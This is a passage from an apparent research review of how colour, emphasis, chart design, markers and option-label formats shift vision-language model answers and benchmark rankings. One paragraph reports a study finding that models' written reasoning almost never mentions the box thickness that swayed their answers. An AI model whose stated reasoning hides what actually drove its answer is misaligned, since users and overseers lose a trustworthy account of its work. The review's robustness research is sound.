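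The low ranges of the LLaVA models are harder to interpret, because a model that barely reads the picture can give the same label whatever the colours and so look robust. The LLaVA models did very badly at answering questions about a pictured passage, as described below. However, IDEFICS2-8B also did very badly at this, and colour clearly affected its labels.

### Hue or emphasis

A green "excellent" might raise the score because the model associates green with good things, or because the word stands out. The highest and lowest values of B_c fit both explanations, since emphasis on positive words should raise the score and emphasis on negative words should lower it, whatever the colour. Comparing the same positive words in green and in red would help to separate the two explanations, and the test set includes both versions.

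Contrast complicates the comparison between hues. Ide and colleagues set each colour's intensity by giving its colour channels a value of 34, 85 or 136 out of 255. A higher value makes the colour more vivid but also lighter, so it stands out less from the white page. The contrast formula that web designers use gives black on white a ratio of 21 to 1. At the highest intensity tested, the ratio is about 15.5 for blue, 10.3 for red, 4.6 for green and 3.8 for yellow. Ide and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the hues for perceived contrast. Still, contrast alone is a poor explanation for the positive shifts in Qwen2-VL-7B, because green and blue produced the largest ones and blue's ratio is more than three times green's.

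The researchers looked for associations with hue by drawing single words such as "good", "bad" and "safe" in every hue and passing the pictures through CLIP, a vision encoder trained together with a text encoder. They measured how far each picture's vector lay along the direction from "bad" to "good" in CLIP's text vectors. Changing only the hue moved the vectors, which lay farther toward "good" for hues near green and less far for hues near blue.

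This shows that an encoder can link hue with evaluation, but it doesn't explain the sentiment results very well. If the link drove the labels, blue should have lowered the scores, yet positive words in blue produced some of Qwen2-VL-7B's largest upward shifts. The two LLaVA models, which do use a CLIP encoder, hardly shifted. Ide and colleagues treat the probe as a diagnostic and do not claim that it reveals the mechanism in every model.

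The evidence for emphasis is better in longer passages. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) examines how far models follow pictured evidence when sources conflict. Turning all the text red or the whole background yellow had only a small effect, but making the same change to just the words containing the answer had a much larger one. *Look Twice* (2026) improved answers by having a model find the evidence relevant to a question and then highlighting that evidence. Highlighting all the retrieved text helped only marginally, as one would expect if highlighting works by setting some words apart from others.

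### Coloured backgrounds and larger models

Background colour can affect how a model rates a single word, even when there is no other text for the word to stand out from. In *Examining the Effects of Background Color on Trust Judgments in Vision-Language Models*, Sugiura, Du and colleagues put words related to trust and distrust on red or blue backgrounds and asked models to score their trustworthiness. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored trust words significantly higher on blue. For distrust words, only GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant difference. Without a neutral background, the comparison can't show whether blue raised the scores or red lowered them. Colour may also have a larger effect here than it would in a contract or a review, because a single word gives the model little other information. But the result makes it unlikely that only small open models respond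 to colour.

Colour may have more influence than other kinds of formatting because models register it better. In tests for *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), most models named the colour of text almost perfectly, and Gemini 3 Flash made no mistakes across eight colours. The best model identified bold, italic and similar styles only 33.6% of the time. The usual error was to call text regular, which happened with 70.5% of bold samples and 80.0% of italic ones. These results don't establish that bold type shifts sentiment labels less than colour does, because a model can respond to a feature that it cannot name.

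### Longer sentences

Ide and colleagues also rendered 100 longer sentences in the same 37 versions, with the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other. In these sentences, position mostly outweighed colour. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-Mistral-7B gave the label that matched the second half 100% of the time, and their colour range was zero. LLaVA-Vicuna-7B gave the label that matched the first half 97% of the time.

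Qwen2-VL-7B had the largest range on short sentences and none on long ones, which fits the idea that presentation matters most when the labels are nearly tied. This may be the case in a short sentence with mixed words, where a little emphasis could change the label. When position already strongly favours one label, colour would not change it.

IDEFICS2-8B is the exception. It followed the first half 93% of the time, yet its colour range rose to 0.78. The 93% must be an average or a baseline figure, because if only 7 of 100 sentences broke the position rule in each colouring, they could move the mean by at most 0.14 either way, for a range of 0.28. A range of 0.78 requires at least 20 sentences to break the rule in one of the two extreme colourings, so colour evidently overrode position quite often in some conditions. Ide and colleagues describe colour as secondary in the long sentences, which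 is too general for this model.

### A wrong word left in black

Fading text can have a similar effect to colouring it, because whatever stays dark stands out. To test this, the researchers took 100 questions with passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. They cut each passage to at most 600 characters around the answer and drew it in an image with the question. They faded the text to one of six grey levels between 1 (practically black) and 240 (nearly white), but kept one word or phrase fully black. This was either the correct answer or a decoy, the word from the passage that CLIP rated closest in meaning to the answer.

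The induced error rate is the share of replies that contain the decoy:

IER = (number of replies that contain the decoy) / N

With N = 100, each percentage point is one question.

| Grey level of the other text | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-Mistral-7B | IDEFICS2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 19% | 27% | 24% |
| 16 | 4% | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| 64 | 4% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| 128 | 4% | 20% | 24% | 27% |
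| 192 | 5% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| 240 | 6% | 25% | 27% | 36% |

At grey 1, the rest of the passage looks as dark as the decoy to a human, so that row is the baseline and only the increase from it can be due to fading. When the rest of the passage was faded to grey 240, IDEFICS2-8B gave the decoy in 12 more replies than at grey 1, LLaVA-Vicuna-7B in 6 more, Qwen2-VL-7B in 2 more and LLaVA-Mistral-7B in no more.

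The increase for IDEFICS2-8B would still be significant under McNemar's test if a dozen questions had gone the other way, while the increase for LLaVA-Vicuna-7B would lose significance if two had. So there is reasonable evidence of a fading effect in one of the four models and weak evidence in another.

Ide and colleagues also scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the reply's words that belong to the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply):

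F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores below are averages over all six grey levels.

| Model | No word in black | Answer in black | Decoy in black |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.738 |

The researchers take the three very low rows as a sign of limited reading, but long replies could also be the cause. A 60-word reply that includes a correct two-word answer has an F1 of 0.06, and a reply that repeats much of the passage would often include the decoy. This kind of reply-format failure could explain why these models produced the decoy in around a quarter of cases even when it didn't stand out. Checking the lengths of the replies would show which explanation is right.

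Only Qwen2-VL-7B answered well enough for its F1 to be informative. Leaving the correct answer black raised its score by 0.083, while leaving the decoy black lowered it by 0.007. Part of the gain probably comes from legibility, because at grey 240 the black answer is almost the only thing on the page that a model can read.

A separate check with single words supports this. Each model's reading accuracy rose sharply within a narrow band of contrast, and the band's position depended on the model and the font size. A slightly lighter grey can therefore leave one model unaffected and another unable to read the text.

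### Answers that someone has already marked

An older experiment produced much larger shifts. In *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, Lim and Lee (2024) showed models images of multiple-choice questions with one option already marked. The questions came from MMLU and from Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations. For MMLU, they filled in the bubble next to an option and coloured its text. For Social IQa, they either filled in the bubble and highlighted the option in yellow, or imitated an ordinary web page with a light blue highlight. They marked each option in turn and compared the models' answers with their answers to an unmarked version.

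The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose an option when it was marked. The low and high figures are for the options with the smallest and largest shifts.

| Model | MMLU, bubble and coloured text | Social IQa, light blue | Social IQa, bubble and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 30 to 45 | 23 to 43 | 22 to 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 to 24 | 6 to 13 | 9 to 17 |
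| Claude Haiku | 4 to 21 | 6 to 15 | 42 to 65 |
| LLaVA | −2 to 1 | not reported | not reported |

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 73.0% on the unmarked MMLU questions and 49.8% when option C was marked. Claude Haiku seemed fairly resistant to marking in earlier tests, but in the yellow version it chose C every time C was marked. Its score of 44% must therefore be the share of questions for which C was correct.

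Lim and Lee call this agreeableness bias. The name points to a serious objection to treating it as presentation bias, because a filled-in bubble adds new content by indicating that someone chose that answer. Following the mark would be sensible if that person knew the subject. The mark in this experiment was uninformative, but the model had no way to infer that.

Lim and Lee largely avoided the objection in one variation, where they doubled the font size of an option without filling in its bubble or colouring it. Large type is a much weaker sign that someone has chosen an answer, yet GPT-4o-mini still tended to give that option a higher probability. The result suggests that emphasis has some effect by itself, but it doesn't show how much of the 65-point shift in Claude Haiku came from the yellow highlight and how much from the bubble.

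### Red circles, blue squares and thicker boxes

Many tests of visual ability draw marks on photographs to show which part a question is about. Only a mark's location matters to the question, so its colour and shape should not affect the answer. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine VLMs on two such tasks in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*. In one, the model identifies which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In the other, it finds the point in a second photograph that corresponds to a marked point in the first. The researchers compared the usual marker, a small red circle with its label above, with 16 alternatives.

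Changing only the marker changed accuracy by as much as 21 points. Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at judging depth with red markers, but Gemini did better with blue ones. No style was best for every model. Size and label position generally mattered more than colour or shape, though a larger marker can hide part of the photograph and a moved label may end up next to a different object. Changing the colour comes closer to changing only the presentation, and its average effect was smaller.

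To check for chance, Feng and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the questions and calculated the difference between two markers on each sample. They counted a difference as significant if zero lay outside the middle 95% of results. All nine models had at least one marker with a significant difference. This is weak evidence for any single model, since 16 independent tests would give at least one false alarm 56% of the time. The chance of all nine models having one by luck is around 0.5%.

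Model rankings are less stable than the accuracies they are based on. In a demonstration with a deliberately chosen set of questions, a larger label font moved InternVL3-8B from fourth place to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score rose from 76.47% to 77.65%, while Gemini's fell by the same amount. The scores are all multiples of 1/85, so each model's result apparently changed by one question. Square markers had a larger effect, lowering InternVL3-8B's score from 76.47% to 63.53%, or 11 fewer correct answers.

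Some marks favour a particular answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. They compared the model's accuracy when the thicker box was around the correct object and when it was around the wrong one. Where the difference was significant, they examined the written reasoning on questions that the model got right with the helpful box and wrong with the misleading one. This reasoning almost never mentioned the box's thickness. Explanations from reasoning models mentioned a written hint much more often, so a user who checks the explanation may notice the influence of a hint but will probably miss that of a thick line.

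Boxes can also affect how models grade images. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to score how well generated pictures matched their instructions. Drawing boxes around the main objects raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05, but hardly changed the scores from GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Hwang and colleagues call such increases unfair inflation. But human annotators gave the indoor scenes 2.48 on average, so the boxes may have helped GPT-4o find objects it had missed. Comparing the model and human scores for each picture would show whether the higher scores were also more accurate.

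### Safeguards

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore styling. Sugiura and colleagues found that such instructions reduced the effect of background colour to a different extent in each model. Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes, but the instruction had almost no effect. Black borders around a picture still raised its scores by 10.1%, compared with 10.4% under the standard prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the increase from borders to 7.4%, but boxes, which had lowered scores by 1.0% under the standard prompt, then raised them by 4.1%.

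Ide and colleagues also propose redrawing the text in a plain style, comparing the answer with one based on extracted text, and adding tests of different styles to standard evaluations. They did not measure how well any of these safeguards would reduce the colour bias they found, and the other studies here offer only indirect evidence.

Redrawing the sentence in black would certainly work in their own test, because the software already has the text, and B_c would be zero by definition. A company that receives a screenshot has to recover the text first. Converting the picture to greyscale would still leave the green words lighter than their black neighbours. Turning every dark pixel black would remove that difference, but faint text might disappear if the threshold is too strict.

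A plain style isn't necessarily neutral. *VTCBench* (2025) switched a test of long conversations to a plain style on a white background, and the scores of Glyph, a model that reads long texts as images, changed noticeably. Redrawing every document in the same style makes answers more consistent, but someone still has to test which style gives the most accurate answers.

Comparing the answer with one from extracted text avoids having to choose a style, provided the extraction is faithful. A VLM used for extraction may silently correct what it reads. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes a test for this: researchers alter words in ordinary web text, render it as a document image and check whether a model copies the altered words or restores the expected ones. Traditional character-recognition programs are a sensible choice for the comparison because they use almost no information about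 which words are likely, even if they handle difficult layouts poorly.

*Loud and Clear* (2026) found that giving a model both the page images and the extracted text of selected regions produced better answers about documents than giving it either alone. Sun and colleagues' results with separate transcription runs suggest a similar benefit. Neither study tested whether the extra text protects against misleading emphasis, and a model given both might still follow the coloured words.

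Removing the styling also removes any meaning it carried. If a spreadsheet shows overdue payments in red, or a contract has a line through a deleted clause, the plain text no longer shows which payments are overdue or which clause was deleted. It would be safer to run the model on both versions and have a person check any document where the outputs disagree, though this takes a second model call for each document.

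Testing across styles is the most developed of the three proposals. Ide and colleagues' test set is one example, and Feng and colleagues have released their photographs with all 16 marker styles. Feng's group recommends averaging results over several styles and treating models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap substantially. They also ask benchmark makers to publish clean photographs with the coordinates of the marks, so that other researchers can redraw the marks in other styles.

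## The same data or problem drawn in different ways

The same table of sales figures can be drawn accurately as a bar, line or pie chart, with different scales and colours. Because software draws the charts from the table, researchers can compute the correct answer to a question from the data and check whether a model still gives it when the chart changes.

### How an accurate chart can mislead

In a bar chart of the values 50 and 55, the second bar looks slightly taller than the first if the axis starts at zero. If the axis is truncated, so that it starts at 45 instead of zero, the bars are 5 and 10 units high. The second is then twice as tall as the first, although its value is only 10% larger. Nothing on the truncated chart is false, and a reader who checks the axis labels can recover both values.

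An inverted axis puts the largest numbers at the bottom, so a line of rising values slopes downwards. A dual-axis chart plots two series against different scales, one on each side. A designer can adjust the scales so that the two lines track each other, suggesting a connection that the data don't support.

*The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLMs on eight misleading chart designs. For each design, it used 100 pairs of charts that showed the same real data, one drawn normally and one drawn misleadingly. The models answered the same seven-point question about both charts, such as how large the difference between two bars was, and nothing in the prompt suggested that a chart might be misleading. Inverted axes significantly shifted the answers of all ten models, compared with nine for changes to the aspect ratio and seven for truncated axes. Gemini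 2.5 Pro was among the least affected, and it identified the inversion in its explanations for 79% of the inverted charts.

A significant shift can still be small, and it may even move an answer closer to the truth. In a follow-up with a mostly different set of models, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, therefore measured how much the misleading design added to the error:

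Deception Score = mean over pairs of ( |M − G| − |O − G| )

Here G is the number of the correct option, O is the model's answer to the ordinary chart, and M is its answer to the misleading one. If the correct option is 3 and the model picks 4 for the ordinary chart and 6 for the misleading one, the pair contributes 3 − 1 = 2.

| Model | Truncated axis | Inverted axis | All eight designs | All eight, after extracting the data |
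|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 1.97 | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 2.19 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 2.09 | 0.638 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.00 | 2.57 | 0.251 | 0.275 |

Inverting the axis causes most of the increase in error. For trend questions, the options run from 1 (strong decrease) to 7 (strong increase), so mistaking a moderate increase (6) for a moderate decrease (2) adds 4 to the error. A model would get an error score of about 2 if it reversed half of the moderate trends, or all of the slight ones. Truncation had a much smaller effect, less than one step on the scale for every model.

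The zero for Qwen3-VL-2B probably doesn't reflect skill. The results give no test statistic for it on truncated axes, as we would expect if it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. A model that ignored the pictures would answer that way.

The follow-up gave little support to the earlier finding on aspect ratio. Only GPT-4o shifted significantly, and its error rose by 0.02. Half of the new charts were stretched and half were compressed, so opposite shifts may have cancelled in the significance test, which checks whether upward and downward changes balance. Increases in error don't cancel in that way, but they were also small for most models.

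### Are people misled too?

Misleading charts fool people too. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 VLMs from 2023 and 2024 two tests that other researchers had already given to people.

| | Ordinary charts | Misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| People, CALVI | 80% | 39% |
| Models, CALVI | 52% | 24% |
| People, CHARTOM | 89% | 49% |
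| Models, CHARTOM | 48% | 22% |

On both CHARTOM and CALVI, misleading charts lowered people's accuracy by about 40 points and the models' by 26 to 28, but the models' accuracy had less room to fall. Across all the misleading charts in the study, it averaged 26.4%, close to the 25.6% expected from guessing. CHARTOM gives the fairer comparison because it asks each question about both an ordinary and a misleading chart. CALVI has 45 misleading charts and only 15 ordinary ones, so its questions can't all be matched in this way.

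Some chart designs affect people and models very differently. When charts encoded values as areas, people answered 91.5% of questions correctly and the models 7.4%. With dual axes, the models did better than people, at 35.5% to 16.1%. Testing a chart only on people could therefore miss errors that models make.

Newer models read ordinary charts very well. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash all beat the human average on a modified version of a standard chart-reading test. But all three did poorly when asked, without leading hints, whether and how a chart was misleading. Spotting a misleading chart is a different skill from reading one correctly, since a model can read a truncated axis properly without mentioning that it is truncated.

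Comparisons across different tests need more care. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) reports 47.95% for its best model on misleading charts and compares this with an average of 39% for the general public. The human figure comes from CALVI, which has different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the model reads misleading charts better than people do.

### Extracting the numbers first

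If a misleading chart's values are still recoverable, a model could extract them before answering. Tonglet and colleagues had three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters extract the data table from each chart, then gave the table alone to a language model. Accuracy rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points on misleading charts but fell by as much as 8.5 points on ordinary ones, because the extracted tables contained mistakes. Drawing a new chart from the extracted table helped less but caused no significant loss on ordinary charts. Warning the model about the exact problem in the chart raised accuracy by at most 4.9 points, which was not significant.

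Giving a model the table together with the original chart also did not help significantly, apparently because the models kept relying on the picture. Mahbub and colleagues (2026) had more success with a fuller record that included the scale and direction of each axis (last column of the earlier table). The picture still had a strong influence, and GPT-4o's score on inverted axes fell only from 1.97 to 1.35. In some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures, the record correctly showed that the axis was inverted, but the model followed the slope of the line anyway. In others, the record contained wrong values. Removing the picture fixes the first kind of failure but makes the second worse, because the model can no longer check the record against the chart.

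Training is another option. *Chart-RL* (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answers that a program could verify, and tested it on 25 kinds of redrawn charts. The model beat ordinary fine-tuning on 18 of them. It did slightly worse on only two, logarithmic scales and changes of scaling, so the gains may not carry over to charts that mislead through their axes.

### From a misread chart to a wrong action

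The errors matter more when a model acts on what it reads. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built 140 pairs of small web tasks. In each task, an agent opens a dashboard, reads a chart and submits a decision, such as which region should get priority. The tasks in a pair differed only in the chart, which was misleading in one of them. Human reviewers checked that the correct judgement could still be made from the misleading chart. Across 13 agents, the success rate was on average more than 34 percentage points lower with the misleading charts.

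GPT-5.4's completion rate fell from 80.0% to 37.1%, or from 112 tasks to 52. Based on the published rates, it lost 62 tasks and gained 2, for a McNemar statistic of about 56, far higher than chance would produce.

In 56 of the 62 losses, GPT-5.4 chose the specific wrong action that the chart was designed to suggest. This pattern was common across the agents, and Li and colleagues take it as a sign that misleading charts redirect decisions instead of merely disrupting them. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each task offered only three kinds of action and one was irrelevant to the decision, so an agent that was simply confused would also tend to pick the plausible wrong action. Some of the charts also mislead by showing only selected data, which arguably changes the content as well as the presentation.

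### Harmless changes of style

Ordinary changes to a chart's style can change answers too. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew each of 1,050 synthetic datasets in eight neutral styles, varying features such as the palette, font, gridlines and plotting software. Three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters gave at least one differing answer across the eight styles on 59% to 73% of questions. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

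Those percentages would be lower with only two styles per question. They may also include trivial differences, because about 30% of the questions ask for a number and any two unequal answers count as a disagreement. The plotting software had more than twice the effect of any other feature. Two programs can differ in many small ways at once, so this doesn't show which detail is responsible.

Taking the most common answer across the eight drawings (or the median for numbers) improved accuracy for all three models, and by more than combining eight replies to the same drawing. But agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a model's errors always split evenly between two wrong answers, any answer it gives more than half the time in the long run must be right, but if it makes the same mistake every time, even a unanimous answer can be wrong. For example, eight attractive redesigns of a chart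 with an inverted axis could all lead to the same wrong trend. Training a model on its own majority answers lowered its accuracy in all five runs that Khanbayov and Kurban tried.

### One problem in three visual forms

A drawing can also present a problem to solve. *ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) generated puzzles such as colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Its presentation study used ten problems from each of six templates and drew every problem in three forms. The map puzzle appeared as territories with borders (form A), a network of points and lines (form B) and a table of neighbouring regions (form C). All three forms came from the same hidden specification, and the same program checked the answers, accepting any valid solution.

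| | Form A | Form B | Form C | Solved in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 56.7% | 60.0% | 95.0% | 41.7% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 38.3% | 33.3% | 63.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex agent's tools | 96.7% | 95.0% | 100% | 91.7% |

The last column is a better measure of robustness than the others, because a model can score similarly in two forms while solving different problems. Qwen solved 34 of the 60 problems in form A and 36 in form B, but only 25 in all three forms. Since it missed just three problems in form C, it solved at most 28 in both A and B. It therefore solved at least 6 problems in A but not in B, and at least 8 in B but not in A. Between forms A and B, the result changed on 14 to 20 of the 60 problems, a flip rate of 23% to 33%.

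Some of those flips would probably have happened with identical pictures, so a baseline requires rerunning each form. The figure for all three forms also can't exceed the score on the hardest form, so a low value can reflect one difficult form as well as inconsistency.

Pan and colleagues point out that they changed the layout, icons, wording and subject matter together, so their study shows that the models are sensitive to presentation but not which change matters. Form C may have done better because it lists the relevant relations in a table for five of the six templates. A separate test on 234 problems supports this explanation. When a written record of the objects, relations and constraints replaced the picture, Qwen's acceptance rate rose from 37.6% to 78.2%, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, without the agent, rose from 72.2% to 93.6%. However, replacing an image with text can change a model's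 answers by itself.

### A harder drawing or a biased answer

To colour a map of ten regions, a reader has to decide which of the 45 possible pairs share a border. The table lists these pairs directly, while the reader has to find them on the map. Most people would probably find the table easier too, at least for checking that no border had been missed. A model may score lower on the map only because the map takes more work, so a lower score alone does not show that the model is biased.

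Bias in the stronger sense means a consistent shift in one direction. The Deception Score can't separate this from difficulty, because it measures the size of an error and ignores its direction. If the correct option is 3, a model that always answers 5 has an average error of 2, and so does a model that answers 1 half of the time and 5 the other half, but only the first errs consistently in one direction. A map with nearly identical shades could cause scattered errors, while a truncated axis should make differences look larger every time. Reporting the average of M − O for each design, with rising and falling trends kept separate, would show whether the errors are scattered or shifted in one direction.

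Human results also help to separate the two. When people do well and models do badly, as with the area charts, the drawing can't be too hard for every reader. But a model's error still matters when people make the same one. A truncated axis can mislead both people and models, and a company that uses a VLM to read the chart still gets the wrong answer.

The ComplexityWorld presentation study reports only whether each solution was valid, so it measures difficulty and inconsistency but can't show a preference among valid solutions. Many of its problems have more than one, so a test for bias could check whether the drawing influences which one the model picks. For example, the model might tend to choose the objects drawn largest or nearest the top.

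## Option labels and punctuation in multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice question, the picture can stay the same down to the last pixel while the text around the answer options changes. Here is an invented question in two of the formats that Rosenthal and colleagues tested:

```
What is the man on the bench holding?
(a) an umbrella
(b) a newspaper
(c) a violin
(d) a kite
```

```
What is the man on the bench holding?
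A. an umbrella, B. a newspaper, C. a violin, D. a kite
```

On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.4% in the first format and 89.9% in the second. It rose from sixth to first among seven models.

### Forty-eight formats

Each option has a label, a delimiter sets the label off from the text, and a separator comes between options. Rosenthal and colleagues combined four label sets (A/B/C/D, a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 and I/II/III/IV), four delimiters (as in A: or A. or A) or (A)) and three separators (line break, comma and semicolon) to make 48 formats. They tested seven open models from 2023 to 2025, whose language models have 3.8 to 7 billion parameters. Besides A-OKVQA, they used MMBench and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which cover several domains, and HRBench-4K and V*Bench, which have high-resolution images. They told the model to reply with the label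 alone and listed the permitted labels, so the instruction also changed slightly with the label set.

Circular evaluation repeats each question, moving every option one place along each time. A question with four options has four versions, and the correct answer appears under each label once. A model that always answered A would score exactly 25% across them, wherever the dataset had originally put the correct answers.

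Circular evaluation turns A-OKVQA's 1,145 questions into 4,580 for each format. Over all models, formats and datasets the study made almost 6.9 million evaluations. (The stated total is 6,807,192, but the counts for the five datasets add up to 6,870,192.)

Even with the order of the options balanced, LLaVA-OneVision favoured certain positions when the labels were Roman numerals. This method rotates the options but keeps the labels in place, so it can't separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separated the two by also listing the labels in reverse order. LLaVA-v1.5-13B favoured A in both ABCD and DCBA, and 1 in both 1234 and 4321, so its preference followed the label.

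### What the average deviations contain

For each model and dataset, Rosenthal and colleagues averaged accuracy over all 48 formats. They then calculated how far the average for formats with one feature, such as numeric labels, was above or below the overall figure.

| Model | Lowest deviation (points) | Highest deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −59 | +20 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −48 | +28 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −18 | +11 |
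| Qwen2.5-VL | −3 | +3 |
| Gemma-3 | −1 | +1 |

Numeric labels alone can account for Phi-3.5's wide range. The model scored zero in all 12 formats with numeric labels. If it had scored exactly 79% in each of the other 36, its mean would be 59.25%, with the numeric formats about 59 points below the mean and the others about 20 points above it. Its actual scores on A-OKVQA are close to that pattern.

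Even where accuracy is stable on average, some format changes have larger effects. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, with double brackets and line breaks, Gemma-3 scored 36.1% with capital letters and 29.7% with lowercase ones. All its replies were valid in both formats. Qwen2.5-VL scored 81.7% on V*Bench with capitals, dots and line breaks, and 73.8% when Roman numerals replaced the capitals.

### Changed answers and rejected replies

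This study used strict scoring. If the correct label was A, "A" counted as right and "A." or "A)" as wrong. The study also limited replies to the number of tokens in the longest permitted label, so a model that began by copying an opening bracket may have reached the limit before finishing its answer. Coverage, the share of replies that are permitted labels, shows how much of a low score could come from such rules. The table compares A-OKVQA results for the two formats from the beginning of this section. Coverage in the second format was 100% for every model.

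| Model | Accuracy, (a) | Coverage, (a) | Accuracy among valid replies, (a) | Accuracy, A. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.3% | 13.9% | 88.6% | 73.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.4% | 47.5% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.3% | 54.0% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Phi-3.5 | 78.7% | 96.2% | 81.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-3 | 78.1% | 100% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Phi-4 | 82.6% | 100% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0% | 100% | 88.0% | 87.3% |

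The fourth column is accuracy divided by coverage. LLaVA-OneVision was right in 89.3% of its valid replies, almost the same as in the other format, so its 47-point drop is mostly a failure to reply in the required format. The comparison is imperfect because the questions with valid replies may be easier than the rest. That probably explains why LLaVA-1.5 seems to do so well on the few questions it gave valid replies to.

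A bound avoids this problem. Even if every invalid reply had been right, accuracy could not exceed

accuracy + (100% − coverage)

For LLaVA-OneVision in the first format, the limit is 94.9%, so invalid replies could account for the whole drop. With Roman numerals, dots and line breaks, the same model scored 59.9% at 99.4% coverage. The limit there is 60.4%, against 91.1% with capital letters, so at least 30 points of that drop must come from the model choosing different answers. Replacing capitals with Roman numerals in this format also lowered its scores on HRBench-4K and V*Bench by about 30 points or more, with coverage of at least 95%.

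Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 scored zero with numeric labels, but their coverage was also 0%, so these are probably reply-format failures too. The larger LLaVA-v1.5-13B did choose between numbered options in the selection-bias study. Reading the rejected replies would show what happened.

Rosenthal and colleagues repeated their analysis using only evaluations with coverage above 75%. Most deviations shrank and the −59 deviation disappeared, but LLaVA-OneVision's deviations now ranged from −21 to +8. Its largest negative deviation grew because excluding its failures raised the mean. Phi-4 became the third most sensitive model.

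The 75% cutoff is lenient, though, since up to a quarter of the replies can still be invalid. With Roman numerals, single brackets and semicolons, Phi-4 scored 68.3% on A-OKVQA at 85.0% coverage. Among valid replies it scored 80.4%, close to its 82.7% with capitals. On HRBench-4K, invalid replies don't explain all of its loss. With commas instead of semicolons it scored 49.6%, and even the limit of 57.3% is below the 63.5% it reached with capitals.

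To estimate the effect of each feature across all models, the researchers fitted a linear mixed model:

accuracy = baseline + label effect + delimiter effect + separator effect + offset for the model and dataset + error

Labeling the options with numbers instead of lowercase letters lowered accuracy by 10 points, while using capital letters raised it by 6. Double brackets lowered accuracy by 5 points compared with a single bracket, and the separator had little effect.

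These averages are a poor guide to any one model. On A-OKVQA, the five models that could answer with numbers scored at most about 1.3 points lower with numbers than with lowercase letters, and two scored much higher. The equation also adds the effects, so it misses failures that occur only when certain formatting choices are combined. For example, with commas between the options, LLaVA-OneVision scored 90.6% with (A), 90.3% with a) and 3.8% with (a).

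### When the ranking changes

Format affected the ranking on A-OKVQA so much that no model was clearly best. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision each came first in some formats. On HRBench-4K, Qwen2.5-VL led in 47 of the 48 formats, and Rosenthal and colleagues describe the effect of format on ranking there as minimal.

The gaps between the models explain much of this contrast. On A-OKVQA, five models had mean scores between 78.0% and 86.8%, so a few points could reorder them. On HRBench-4K, each model was 3 to 14 points ahead of the next. The lower rankings still changed by more than "minimal" suggests. With dots and line breaks in both cases, switching the labels from capital letters to Roman numerals moved LLaVA-OneVision from a tie for third place to sixth.

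A-OKVQA questions usually label the options with lowercase letters in double brackets and put them on separate lines, the format that caused so many invalid replies. LLaVA-1.5 scored 12.3% in this format and 79.1% when the labels were capitals with dots. Published A-OKVQA scores may be off by less than 67 points, because a scoring program that accepted "(a)" for "a" might recover many of the lost answers. Two published scores are hard to compare unless they used the same format and scoring rule.

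### Three corrections for option bias

Rosenthal and colleagues tested whether three corrections developed for other problems, mainly the order of options, also help with format.

PriDe estimates how much a model favours each label regardless of the question. It gets this prior from a set of calibration questions with rotated options, then divides it out:

corrected probability of a label ∝ observed probability / prior

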